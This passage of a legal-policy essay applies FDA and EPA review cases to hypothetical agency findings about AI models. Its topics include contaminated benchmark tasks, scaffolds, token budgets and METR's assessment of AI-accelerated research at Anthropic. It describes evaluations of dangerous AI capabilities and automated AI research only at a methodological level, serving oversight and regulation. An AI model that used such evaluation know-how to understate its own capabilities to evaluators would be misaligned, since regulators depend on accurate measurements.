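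Vanda answered with declarations from five experts and asked for a hearing. The statute gives applicants an "opportunity for a hearing", but under FDA regulations the agency can refuse one if there is no genuine dispute about an important fact. In February 2024 the FDA refused both the hearing and the application.

### Why the refusal of a hearing failed

Judge Bradley Garcia, writing for a unanimous panel, accepted that the FDA doesn't have to hold a hearing for every applicant. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the Supreme Court had let the agency withdraw approvals without a hearing when one would obviously be futile, and Garcia saw no reason to treat new applications differently. But because the phrase "adequate and well-controlled" is general, the FDA had to show that Vanda's evidence was "conclusively deficient". Courts defer more when the agency has measured the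 evidence against a precise standard in its regulations.

Two sleep specialists had explained the link between sleepiness and impairment over many pages and cited research connecting scores on the sleepiness scale with mental performance, but the FDA treated the link as Vanda's assumption. The FDA's criticisms of that research were mostly minor. It dismissed two studies because the volunteers were Swedish or Chinese, and another because its version of the scale used slightly different labels. It also suggested that participants might not realize that "rather alert" means less alert than "alert".

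The agency's better statistical objection was that Vanda hadn't specified in advance how it would analyze some of the next-day results. Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data are more likely to find an effect that is only luck. Garcia said that such a flaw might have been enough to refuse a hearing if Vanda hadn't responded to it. But another of Vanda's experts had pooled the three trials and argued that the risk was negligible, and the FDA's decision didn't directly address his analysis. A footnote cited a response from the agency's drug center, but Garcia thought this only confirmed that the experts disagreed and that a hearing was the way to resolve the disagreement.

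The judge dealt with the FDA's objection to the laboratory proxy in a footnote. The agency had complained in its decision that two of the trials involved no travel, but it hardly raised this in its brief, and Vanda's experts had answered it in detail. The ruling is therefore weak authority on whether a simulated time shift is a good substitute for a flight.

The court agreed that the FDA could require evidence on both symptoms, and that it could refuse to consider approving the drug only for jet-lag insomnia because Vanda had proposed this too late. It sent the case back without finding that tasimelteon works for jet lag. On March 2, 2026, the FDA agreed to hold a formal evidentiary hearing, which BriefGlance's *FDA Grants Rare Hearing for Vanda's Jet Lag Drug After Court Reversal* calls the first of its kind in over 40 years. The law firm Arnold & Porter wrote in *The Demise of FDA's Administrative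 Summary Judgment Standard* (2025) that the ruling could set off an "avalanche" of challenges to refused hearings. Such challenges seem likely only from companies that can match Vanda's detailed evidence.

### A proxy task for an AI model

Suppose a licensing law requires developers to show that a model can't help a novice grow a dangerous virus. A developer has novices write laboratory plans, half using the model and half using an ordinary search engine, and finds no difference in quality. The agency replies that the test measured written plans, not success in a laboratory. The FDA reasonably made the same objection to the sleepiness scales. The developer would need research showing that people who write better plans also do better at harmless laboratory procedures.

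If the developer supplied that research and the agency called the link a mere assumption, *Vanda* would be a useful precedent, but probably only if the licensing law also offered a hearing. Garcia was deciding whether there was a real dispute between experts, not who was right. Without a right to a hearing, a court would apply ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review, and the agency would usually win if it specifically answered the developer's experts, as the EPA did in *Huntsman*.

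The agency could also protect itself by writing a precise standard beforehand. A regulation might require evidence of incapability to include laboratory trials, or hacking tests with a budget of at least 50 million tokens. The agency could then reject an application without a hearing if it plainly lacked such evidence. But a precise standard for AI tests may be out of date within a year.

When the agency has the burden of proof, the proxy argument favors the developer. An agency that bans a model because it broke into practice networks assumes a link between that result and the model's ability to break into real ones. The developer can argue, in the FDA's words, that this link cannot be assumed.

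### Makena and the larger trial

The FDA withdrew Makena over a result that did not repeat. Doctors injected the drug, a synthetic hormone, to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA approved it in 2011 (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*) under its accelerated procedure, which gets drugs to market on early data but requires the company to confirm later that they work (Michigan Public, 2023).

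The early data came from a trial that Paul Meis and colleagues published in 2003. They randomly assigned 463 pregnant American women to weekly injections of the hormone or a placebo, in a 2:1 ratio. Of the women given the hormone, 36.3% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those given the placebo. The 95% interval for the difference is about 9 to 28 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

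The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, used the same weekly dose and the same two-to-one split but enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries. It found almost no difference between the drug and placebo. Births before 35 weeks, one of its two main measures, came to 11.0% with the drug and 11.5% with placebo. About 5% of newborns in each group had serious complications or died. For births before 37 weeks, the measure on which the drug had done so well in the first trial, the rates were 23.1% with the drug and 21.9% with placebo.

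The manufacturer, by then Covis Pharma, argued that the two trials had studied different populations. Most women in PROLONG lived outside the United States, largely in Russia and Ukraine, partly because few American women would risk being given a placebo once doctors were recommending the drug. About 59% of the women in the first trial were Black, compared with about 7% in PROLONG, and the women in PROLONG were generally at lower risk.

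Lower risk can't by itself explain the result. Covis's argument also requires the drug to work in high-risk women and do almost nothing for lower-risk women. In the first trial, the drug had cut early births by about a third. A similar cut in PROLONG would have reduced the rate from 21.9% to about 14.5%, a difference of more than seven points. The trial's margin of error on that measure was about four points, so it should have detected such an effect.

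The FDA looked for that pattern and didn't find it. In PROLONG, the drug didn't clearly help any group, whether the agency divided the women by race, country or history of premature births. In the first trial, Black women and other women had benefited about equally, so the smaller share of Black women in PROLONG couldn't account for the difference between the two trials' results. Optum's *FDA announces decision to withdraw Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate)* (2023) summarizes the agency's conclusion that nobody had shown the drug to be effective in any subgroup, including women at high risk.

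The evidence from subgroups was not conclusive. PROLONG included only 391 American women, of whom 15.6% gave birth before 35 weeks with the drug and 17.6% with placebo. The margin of error on that two-point difference is about eight points, so the result is barely compatible with the ten-point reduction in births before 35 weeks that the first trial had found. This uncertainty counted against Covis, because the accelerated procedure lets the FDA withdraw a drug when the required trial fails to confirm its benefit. It would have been a serious gap in the FDA's case if the agency had needed to prove that the drug was useless for American women.

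There was also some reason to doubt the first trial. Its planners had expected about 37% of untreated women to deliver early, but 55% of the placebo group did. The women on the drug delivered early about as often as the planners had expected untreated women to. An unusual placebo group could therefore plausibly explain at least part of the original benefit, though nobody can prove it.

At an FDA hearing in October 2022, outside experts voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The Commissioner and the Chief Scientist jointly issued the final decision, and approval ended on April 6, 2023 (FDA, 2023). Fortune (2023) reports that this was the first drug approved on promising early data that the agency had formally forced off the market, because other manufacturers had withdrawn theirs voluntarily. The article also lists side effects, including blood clots and depression, that could not be justified without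 a confirmed benefit.

This decision is a good example of how regulators handle conflicting tests, but a developer couldn't cite it as precedent that binds a judge, because it came from an agency rather than a court.

### A failed repeat test of an AI model

Suppose a second government laboratory tests the AI model in the invented case on 160 new practice networks, with the same scaffold and ten tries per task. The model succeeds on 40, or 25%, compared with 65% in the first agency's test. The first agency says that its networks ran older software, which is easier to attack. This is equivalent to Covis's argument, and the second laboratory can check it in the same way. If 30 of its networks also ran older software and the model broke into eight of them, the success rate on those networks is 27%. That is 38 points below 65%, with a margin of error of about 22 points, so the software's age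 probably doesn't explain the difference.

With only six such networks, the check would settle little, so the outcome would depend on who had the burden of proof. An agency required to prove the capability would struggle, while a developer required to disprove it would still have to explain the first agency's 26 successes.

The comparison with Makena does not hold if the second laboratory used a smaller token budget or a simpler scaffold. Both drug trials gave the same dose, so a smaller dose could not explain PROLONG's failure. An AI model that succeeds with 50 million tokens and then fails with 2 million has, in effect, received a smaller dose. The cases also differ because a drug's average benefit can turn out to be a statistical accident, whereas an AI model that broke into a network once, without leaked answers or a scoring error, is capable of doing so. A failed repeat is therefore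 stronger evidence against a claimed success rate than against the claim that the model can succeed at all.

### E-cigarettes and the studies the FDA wanted

*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) is a tobacco case, but the Supreme Court's reasoning applies to agencies generally. Under a 2009 statute, a company needs the FDA's permission to sell new tobacco products, including e-cigarettes. The company must show that the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA weighs the likelihood that smokers will switch to the product against the likelihood that young people will start using it.

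While companies prepared their applications, the FDA issued guidance, answered questions and held public meetings. In 2021 it rejected many applications for fruit-, candy- and dessert-flavored vapes. The applicants complained of what the Fifth Circuit called a "regulatory switcheroo" (Howe, *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*). The Fifth Circuit ruled for them, but in April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed most of that decision.

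The Court applied the change-in-position doctrine, which Hall describes in two steps in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C*. A court first asks whether the agency changed its position. If it did, the court asks whether the agency showed that it was aware of the change and gave good reasons for it. The reasons don't have to be better than those for the old policy, but the agency must consider people who had seriously relied on the old policy.

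The applicants alleged that the FDA had changed its position in four ways. They said it had told them that long-term or randomized studies probably wouldn't be necessary, then faulted them for not having any. They said it had let them choose which products to compare theirs with, then demanded a comparison between sweet flavors and tobacco flavor. They also said it had dropped an earlier distinction between types of device, and that it had called their plans for keeping products away from children critical, then ignored those plans.

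The Court rejected the first three claims because the FDA had never committed itself to a position. Justice Samuel Alito described an agency that was "feeling its way" toward one and had avoided saying exactly what applicants must submit. The ruling seems harsh on companies that had tried to follow the guidance, since an agency can escape the doctrine by being vague. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected to Alito's description in a short concurrence because she thought the FDA had been giving applicants flexibility, not searching for a standard.

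Alito also wrote that the statute lets the FDA decide which scientific evidence is good enough. Hall expects this to matter for drugs and medical devices, whose statutes use similar language. The same reasoning would help an AI agency if Congress gave it a comparable power to judge the evidence developers submit.

### When a mistake is harmless

The FDA did not, however, dispute before the Supreme Court that ignoring the marketing plans was a mistake. It argued that the mistake was harmless because it would have refused the applications anyway. The applicants replied that a court must send a decision back unless the law had required the agency to refuse. The Court thought both sides went too far and returned the question to the Fifth Circuit.

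The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) points out that, under the opinion, an agency can't always avoid a remand by showing that it would have reached the same result. But the Court didn't say when that showing is enough. It also assumed, without deciding, that the change-in-position doctrine covers nonbinding guidance, because nobody had argued otherwise. Most of the federal government's published advice on testing AI models is nonbinding, so the answer to this second question could decide a developer's case.

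Appeals courts have since dealt with similar refusals. In *Drip More LLC v. FDA* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that the FDA had explained why it didn't consider the company's marketing plan, and that any error was harmless. The company had offered no evidence that its flavors posed less risk to young people than other flavors.

Nine days later, in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), the Fifth Circuit held instead that the FDA should have made a formal rule and invited public comment before demanding comparative studies. The court accepted that, after *Wages*, it couldn't call the demand itself arbitrary, but the Supreme Court had expressly left the procedural question open. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that the demand bound the FDA's reviewers, applied to an unlimited number of future applicants and amounted to a ban. The FDA had refused more than 1.2 million flavored products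 and authorized only a handful.

Those numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the FDA could have reviewed each application individually and still refused a million of them if nearly all lacked the same evidence. The refusal letter in the case also said that the FDA would consider other reliable evidence besides randomized trials and long-term studies, and in May 2026 the agency authorized mango and blueberry products. The court's point about two internal memoranda was stronger. The companies said the memoranda had required staff to refuse any menthol application without a comparison, and if so, the FDA had decided to refuse such applications before reading them.

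*Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication*, by Keller and Heckman, the law firm that won the case, acknowledges that the ruling doesn't authorize any product or stop the FDA from considering comparative evidence. The two appeals courts now disagree about whether the demand was a rule. Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) predicts that the FDA will seek further review.

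### A protocol that changes between models

An agency that tests AI models will have to keep changing its protocol, because better scaffolds appear and newer models can use larger budgets. Suppose it gives one company's model one try per task in the spring, then gives a rival's model ten tries per task in the fall. The rival complains that the agency changed the threshold without saying so.

Under *Wages*, the rival would first have to identify a position that the agency had abandoned. A regulation promising one try would count, but a draft guide saying that one try "may be sufficient" probably wouldn't, and having tested one earlier model that way might not either. If the agency had changed its position, it could defend the change by acknowledging it and citing evidence that attackers usually get several tries.

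The rival would also have a weaker claim of reliance than the e-cigarette companies, which had paid for studies that the FDA then found inadequate. A developer whose model the government tests may have spent nothing because of the old protocol. Its claim would be much stronger under a licensing law if it had spent months running tests to the agency's published specification and the agency then rejected them for using too few tries.

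An agency may find it easier to establish whether a change in protocol was harmless for an AI model than for an e-cigarette. Nobody could rerun the FDA's decision to see what it would have done after reading the marketing plans, but an agency can rerun 40 tasks under the old protocol. With a threshold of 20, a fall in the score from 26 to 25 would show that the change did not affect the finding, while a fall to 4 would show that it did. The agency would have to rerun the tasks before it issued its decision, though, or a court might refuse to consider the result.

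The agency also can't compare the two models' scores if it tested them under different protocols. AISI's time-horizon estimates rose about sevenfold with a larger token budget, so an agency that gave only the second model the larger budget could report a sevenfold increase in capability between two identical models. Openly announcing the new protocol would satisfy the change-in-position doctrine, but to compare the models, the agency would have to test the first one again with the larger budget.

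## A worked challenge to a finding that AI research has been automated

Evaluators who ask whether AI is speeding up AI research also have to compare models over time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. METR also thought that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. No government had made a finding on the subject, so there was nothing to challenge in court, but any government making one would have to rely on similar evidence.

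### What Anthropic's threshold requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The second condition requires the company to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing, accounts for much of the doubling.

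Progress compounds, so doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. In the policy's example, a company triples both its computing and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling that rate would mean a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing still only triples, the algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which would normally take three years.

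Researchers would have to speed up by more than algorithmic progress does. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, assumes that labor and computing for experiments matter about equally. The pace of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labor, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labor. She raises this to roughly ten because easy discoveries run out sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve. The match isn't strong support, because when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, it found the sample too small and noted that people judge their own speed-up badly.

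Anthropic clarified the threshold in April 2026 because readers could have taken "doubling" to refer to either overall progress or researchers' productivity. By Cotra's figures, the two readings differ by a factor of about five.

### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

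That ratio depends heavily on the analyst's choices. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analyzing the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so an outsider with only public models would have found less acceleration.

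The analyst must also decide when the faster trend began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's earlier model Mythos Preview, shows that moving the starting point by one model changed the measured acceleration from 1.86 to 4.28. Based on interviews with the people involved, Anthropic attributed that jump to human research, but said the details were too sensitive to publish.

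METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, not twice as fast. The policy's baseline could be read as either the earlier pace or the pace without AI, and the choice could decide whether Anthropic has met its threshold.

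### Why METR and Anthropic could differ

Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was accelerating the company's progress by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. "Less than 2" was therefore accurate but misleading, since few readers would have guessed 1.97.

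The two sides were closer on the substance. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

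Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about the direction of the research and the second is about a single model. Waiting for benchmark scores would delay a finding, since they arrive after the research that produced them. But outsiders can't check a forecast that the company keeps private, and METR's list of redacted material includes forecasts for future models.

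METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so it can't show whether progress has doubled. Two competent analysts could therefore disagree without either making a mistake, and a court would have little reason to prefer one analyst's reading to that of an agency that had explained its choice.

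### A hypothetical finding

Suppose Congress passes a law requiring a license to use or sell any AI model that can complete at least 50% of the tasks in AI research. The agency has to prove that a model meets this threshold, and ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review applies. It tests a model on 80 tasks, such as finding a fault in a training run or reproducing a published result. The model solves 50, so the agency finds that it has crossed the threshold. The developer sues, relying on these results:

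| Version of the test | Tasks solved | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's test | 50 of 80 | 62.5% | 52% to 73% |
| Without 12 contaminated tasks | 38 of 68 | 55.9% | 44% to 68% |
| Contaminated tasks counted as failures | 38 of 80 | 47.5% | 37% to 58% |
| Developer's simpler scaffold | 34 of 80 | 42.5% | 32% to 53% |
| Developer's rerun of the agency's test | 39 of 80 | 48.8% | 38% to 60% |

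The agency could use the score to support a finding that the model can do half the tasks, but not a finding that AI has doubled the pace of progress or automated research altogether. If the model instantly did 62.5% of a researcher's work, the researcher would finish in 37.5% of the usual time, or about 2.7 times as fast. On Cotra's assumption, algorithms would then improve about 1.6 times as fast. If computing contributes half of all progress and grows as before, overall progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast.

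### Twelve contaminated tasks

The developer shows that solutions to 12 tasks were in the model's training data and that the model solved all 12. Without those tasks, its success rate falls to 55.9% and the interval includes the threshold, so the developer argues that the agency no longer has proof.

The agency can reply that 55.9% is still more than half. If every success rate was equally plausible before the test, there is about an 84% chance that the true rate exceeds 50%. That is enough if the law requires the agency to show only that the model more likely than not meets the threshold, but not if the agency's own rules require 95% confidence.

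The developer wants to count the 12 leaked tasks as failures, which would put the model's score below half. Dropping them is fairer, because a model that solves 55.9% of clean tasks would probably have solved about seven of the 12 without help. As in *Portland Cement*, the agency has to answer a specific criticism that could change the result. It would probably win if it had recalculated the score before deciding and explained why 55.9% was sufficient, but would probably lose if it had ignored the leak, even if its conclusion was right.

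### A simpler scaffold

The same model solves only 34 tasks with the developer's simpler scaffold. The developer attributes the other 16 successes to the agency's programmers.

This argument is weaker here than in a hacking case, because the people most likely to automate AI research are AI companies, which can build excellent scaffolds. If the developer's researchers use a better scaffold than the agency gave the model in its test, the agency should say so. The agency could also run a much weaker model in its own scaffold. If that model solved only nine of the 80 tasks, the scaffold clearly wasn't responsible for most of the tested model's success.

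The developer needs to show how the agency's scaffold distorted the result, as the engine maker in *Natl Petrochem* failed to do. It might find that the scaffold supplied the research ideas and left the model only to write the code. If the agency had no answer to that, its finding would be at serious risk of being overturned, because the law concerns doing research. Otherwise the agency would probably win.

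### A generous budget

Suppose the agency also allowed five tries per task and a very large token budget. An AI company has that budget, though a criminal might not. A forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz says, presumably as a loose guess, that companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than the public can. Researchers can also often tell which of the five tries worked by running the code and checking whether the new method trains a better model.

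The developer's better argument is cost. Anthropic's policy treats replacing researchers as competitive only if the cost is within a factor of five. If the agency spent $20,000 on a task that a person does for $2,000, the model can do the task, but nobody would use it that way for long. Whether this matters depends on what "can complete" means in the law. The agency would be vulnerable if it had never explained its budget, just as the agency in *Dow AgroSciences* never explained why it assumed 96 hours of exposure. If it had given reasons for its budget and published the cost per task, it would probably win.

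### A rerun that falls below the threshold

The developer reruns the agency's exact test and gets 39 successes, one short of the threshold. Chance could explain the difference between the two runs, but not especially well. Even if chance had the largest possible effect on every task, two runs would differ by 11 or more successes only about one time in ten. The two sides may instead have used slightly different versions of the model, or a server may have failed during one run.

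The agency could answer that the two runs average 44.5 successes, or 55.6%. It would do better to compare the logs and rerun the tasks where the results differ. As in *Huntsman* and the 2001 *Appalachian Power* case, the outcome would probably depend more on the agency's explanation than on the number 39. This is the developer's best objection if the agency ran its test only once and then refused to look at the rerun.

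### When the agency finds that a model has not crossed the threshold

Now suppose the agency itself uses the simple scaffold, gets 34 of 80 and exempts the model from licensing. The developer has no reason to sue, so any challenge would have to come from someone else. A rival that has to pay for its own license might have standing, which in federal court requires a concrete injury. A member of the public who fears faster AI progress probably wouldn't.

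The rival would argue that an available scaffold raises the score to 62.5%, and that even the agency's own interval, 32% to 53%, includes 50%. The rival's closest precedent is *Ohio*, in which the EPA relied on a method that had underestimated pollution elsewhere. If the rival had shown the agency the higher score in time, it would have a good chance of winning, even if the agency had used the same scaffold for every company.

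The agency might also point out that the model scores no higher than its predecessor. This can mean that the test can no longer detect improvement. In the August report, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident about one unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

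Studies of people can miss a speed-up too. In February 2026, METR (2026) said its latest experiment on software developers had become unreliable, partly because many refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Losing them probably made AI look less useful. Evidence from companies' output is also hard to interpret. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic merges each day that its researchers are more than twice as productive. But he assumes that each line is as good as before, and some of his colleagues disagree.

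Even if the rival wins, the agency might run a better test and grant the exemption again.

### Raising the objection in time

The developer should send all its objections and results to the agency before the decision. In *United States v. L.A. Tucker Truck Lines* (1952), a trucking company first complained in court that the official who heard its case had not been properly appointed. The Supreme Court refused to consider the complaint because the agency could have dealt with it earlier. When an agency makes a general rule, it is usually enough that someone raised the point with the agency.

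The waiver rule has exceptions. A company can hardly waive an objection if the agency gave it no chance to object, as with the June letter about Fable 5. In *Oklahoma Department of Environmental Quality v. EPA* (2014), the D.C. Circuit said an agency has to justify its key assumptions even if nobody questions them. A developer could argue that the scaffold is a key assumption, but it would have trouble arguing that 12 particular tasks are.

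Exceptions for late evidence are rarer. The D.C. Circuit once listed many situations in which judges may look outside the administrative record, but in *Hill Dermaceuticals v. FDA* (2013) it limited these exceptions, at most, to gross procedural failures, such as a record too incomplete to review. If the developer ran its simpler scaffold too late, it could ask the agency to reopen the case. Under *ICC v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers* (1987), courts can review a refusal to reopen when the request rests on new evidence or changed circumstances, but not when it alleges only that the agency got the original decision wrong. A developer that could have run the test earlier may struggle to show that the result is new evidence.

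### Errors that do not change the result

In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), which concerned incomplete notices to veterans claiming benefits, the Supreme Court said that whoever challenges a decision normally has to show that an error harmed them. In the hypothetical case, one scoring mistake would leave 49 successes and not change the finding, but 11 mistakes would leave 39, which could change it.

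It is harder to say whether including the contaminated tasks was a harmless error. If the agency reasoned only that the model solved more than half the tasks, a judge can see that 38 of 68 is still more than half. If the agency relied on the whole interval being above 50%, its reasoning fails because the corrected interval extends below 50%. Under *Chenery*, its lawyers can't switch to a looser standard in court.

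An evaluator has more freedom than a judge to accept a conclusion despite bad reasoning. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared.

The agency can protect its finding by giving independent reasons for it. In *BDPCS v. FCC* (2003), the D.C. Circuit said it would uphold a decision if any one of the agency's grounds was valid, unless the challenger showed that the agency wouldn't have acted on that ground alone. If the agency had also measured a large speed-up among the developer's own researchers, its finding might stand without the benchmark, provided the law let the agency rely on such evidence.

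### Vacatur or remand without vacatur

*Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993) supplies the usual test for choosing a remedy. The Commission had to recover its costs through fees on the companies it regulated. Allied-Signal, which processed uranium, said that foreign competition prevented it from passing its fee on to customers. The Commission had exempted nonprofit colleges partly because they couldn't pass on their fees, but it didn't adequately explain why Allied-Signal was different.

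The D.C. Circuit sent the fee rule back without cancelling it. The court weighed how serious the flaw was, and so how likely the Commission was to have chosen wrongly, against "the disruptive consequences of an interim change that may itself be changed". The Commission might well find a good explanation, and cancelling the rule would have forced it to refund fees that it probably couldn't collect again.

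In the hypothetical finding, the contamination looks repairable, since the agency can recalculate the score and explain why 55.9% is enough. A court would probably leave the license requirement in force. A grading program that accepted broken code would be much more serious, because nobody would know how many of the 50 successes were real.

The second factor depends on what the developer would do without the restriction. If it plans to let anyone download the model, the effects of vacatur would be irreversible, and the agency has a strong argument for keeping the restriction. If the model would stay on the developer's servers, the government could restrict it again later. A license requirement also delays the developer in ways it can't make up, particularly if rivals are using similar models to speed up their own research.

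Some judges doubt that remand without vacatur is lawful. In *Checkosky v. SEC* (1994), Judge Raymond Randolph of the D.C. Circuit argued that the APA's instruction to "set aside" arbitrary decisions requires courts to vacate them. His court still uses the remedy, so a developer that proves the finding arbitrary may still not free its model from restrictions.

### When the developer has replaced the model

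A developer can easily replace a model before a remand ends. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to decide Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, even on an expedited schedule, while Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in five months. The agency may then take much longer to respond to a remand. In *In re Core Communications* (2008), the D.C. Circuit set the Federal Communications Commission a deadline to justify payment rules that the court had sent back without vacatur six years earlier.

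If the developer has retired the model, the government may argue that the case is moot. Courts make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to be fully reviewed and are likely to affect the same party again. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court heard a dispute over government contracts that were already complete, because less than two years was too short for full review. A developer that releases a model every few months and faces the same test each time would have a good argument for this exception.

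Winning would still help the developer if the agency plans to use the same 80 tasks on the next model, or presumes that a restricted model's successor is at least as capable. A ruling that the scaffold needs justification would then affect every later test. But if the successor solves 60 of 68 clean tasks, the developer will still need a license to sell it, despite winning the challenge over the earlier model, which nobody uses.

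Retiring the model also limits what the agency can repair. The agency can use old logs to drop contaminated tasks, but it needs the model to try another scaffold or repeat the test. If it kept no access to the model, it may be unable to fix the more serious flaws, and the court might then vacate the finding. The court would have less reason to do so if the developer had deleted the only copy.

### A record that could survive review

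An agency that expects a challenge could prepare for most of these objections before it decides. Its record should contain:

- the exact claim, including who would use the model, at what cost, and how certain the agency has to be
- evidence that the 80 tasks represent AI research, and reasons for setting the threshold at half
- results from at least two scaffolds and several budgets, with a weaker model in the same scaffold for comparison
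- a rule for contaminated tasks, chosen before scoring, and the result under the alternative rule
- repeated runs, with an explanation of any large differences between them
- the developer's objections and test results, with a specific answer to each
- any independent grounds for the decision, and whether the agency would act on each one alone
- the complete logs, and an arrangement to keep the model available until the litigation ends

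A finding about the pace of progress would need more than one measure. Epoch AI uses four metrics in its test for acceleration, including its capabilities index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index. The agency should also report how its result changes with the starting date and the companies included.

Running 80 tasks three times in each of two scaffolds takes 480 runs. AISI paid an average of $10 for a hacking run, and at that rate the 480 runs would cost less than $5,000, though research tasks that involve training other models would cost far more. The agency could repeat only the tasks whose results are in doubt, as long as it chose them by a rule it had written down beforehand.
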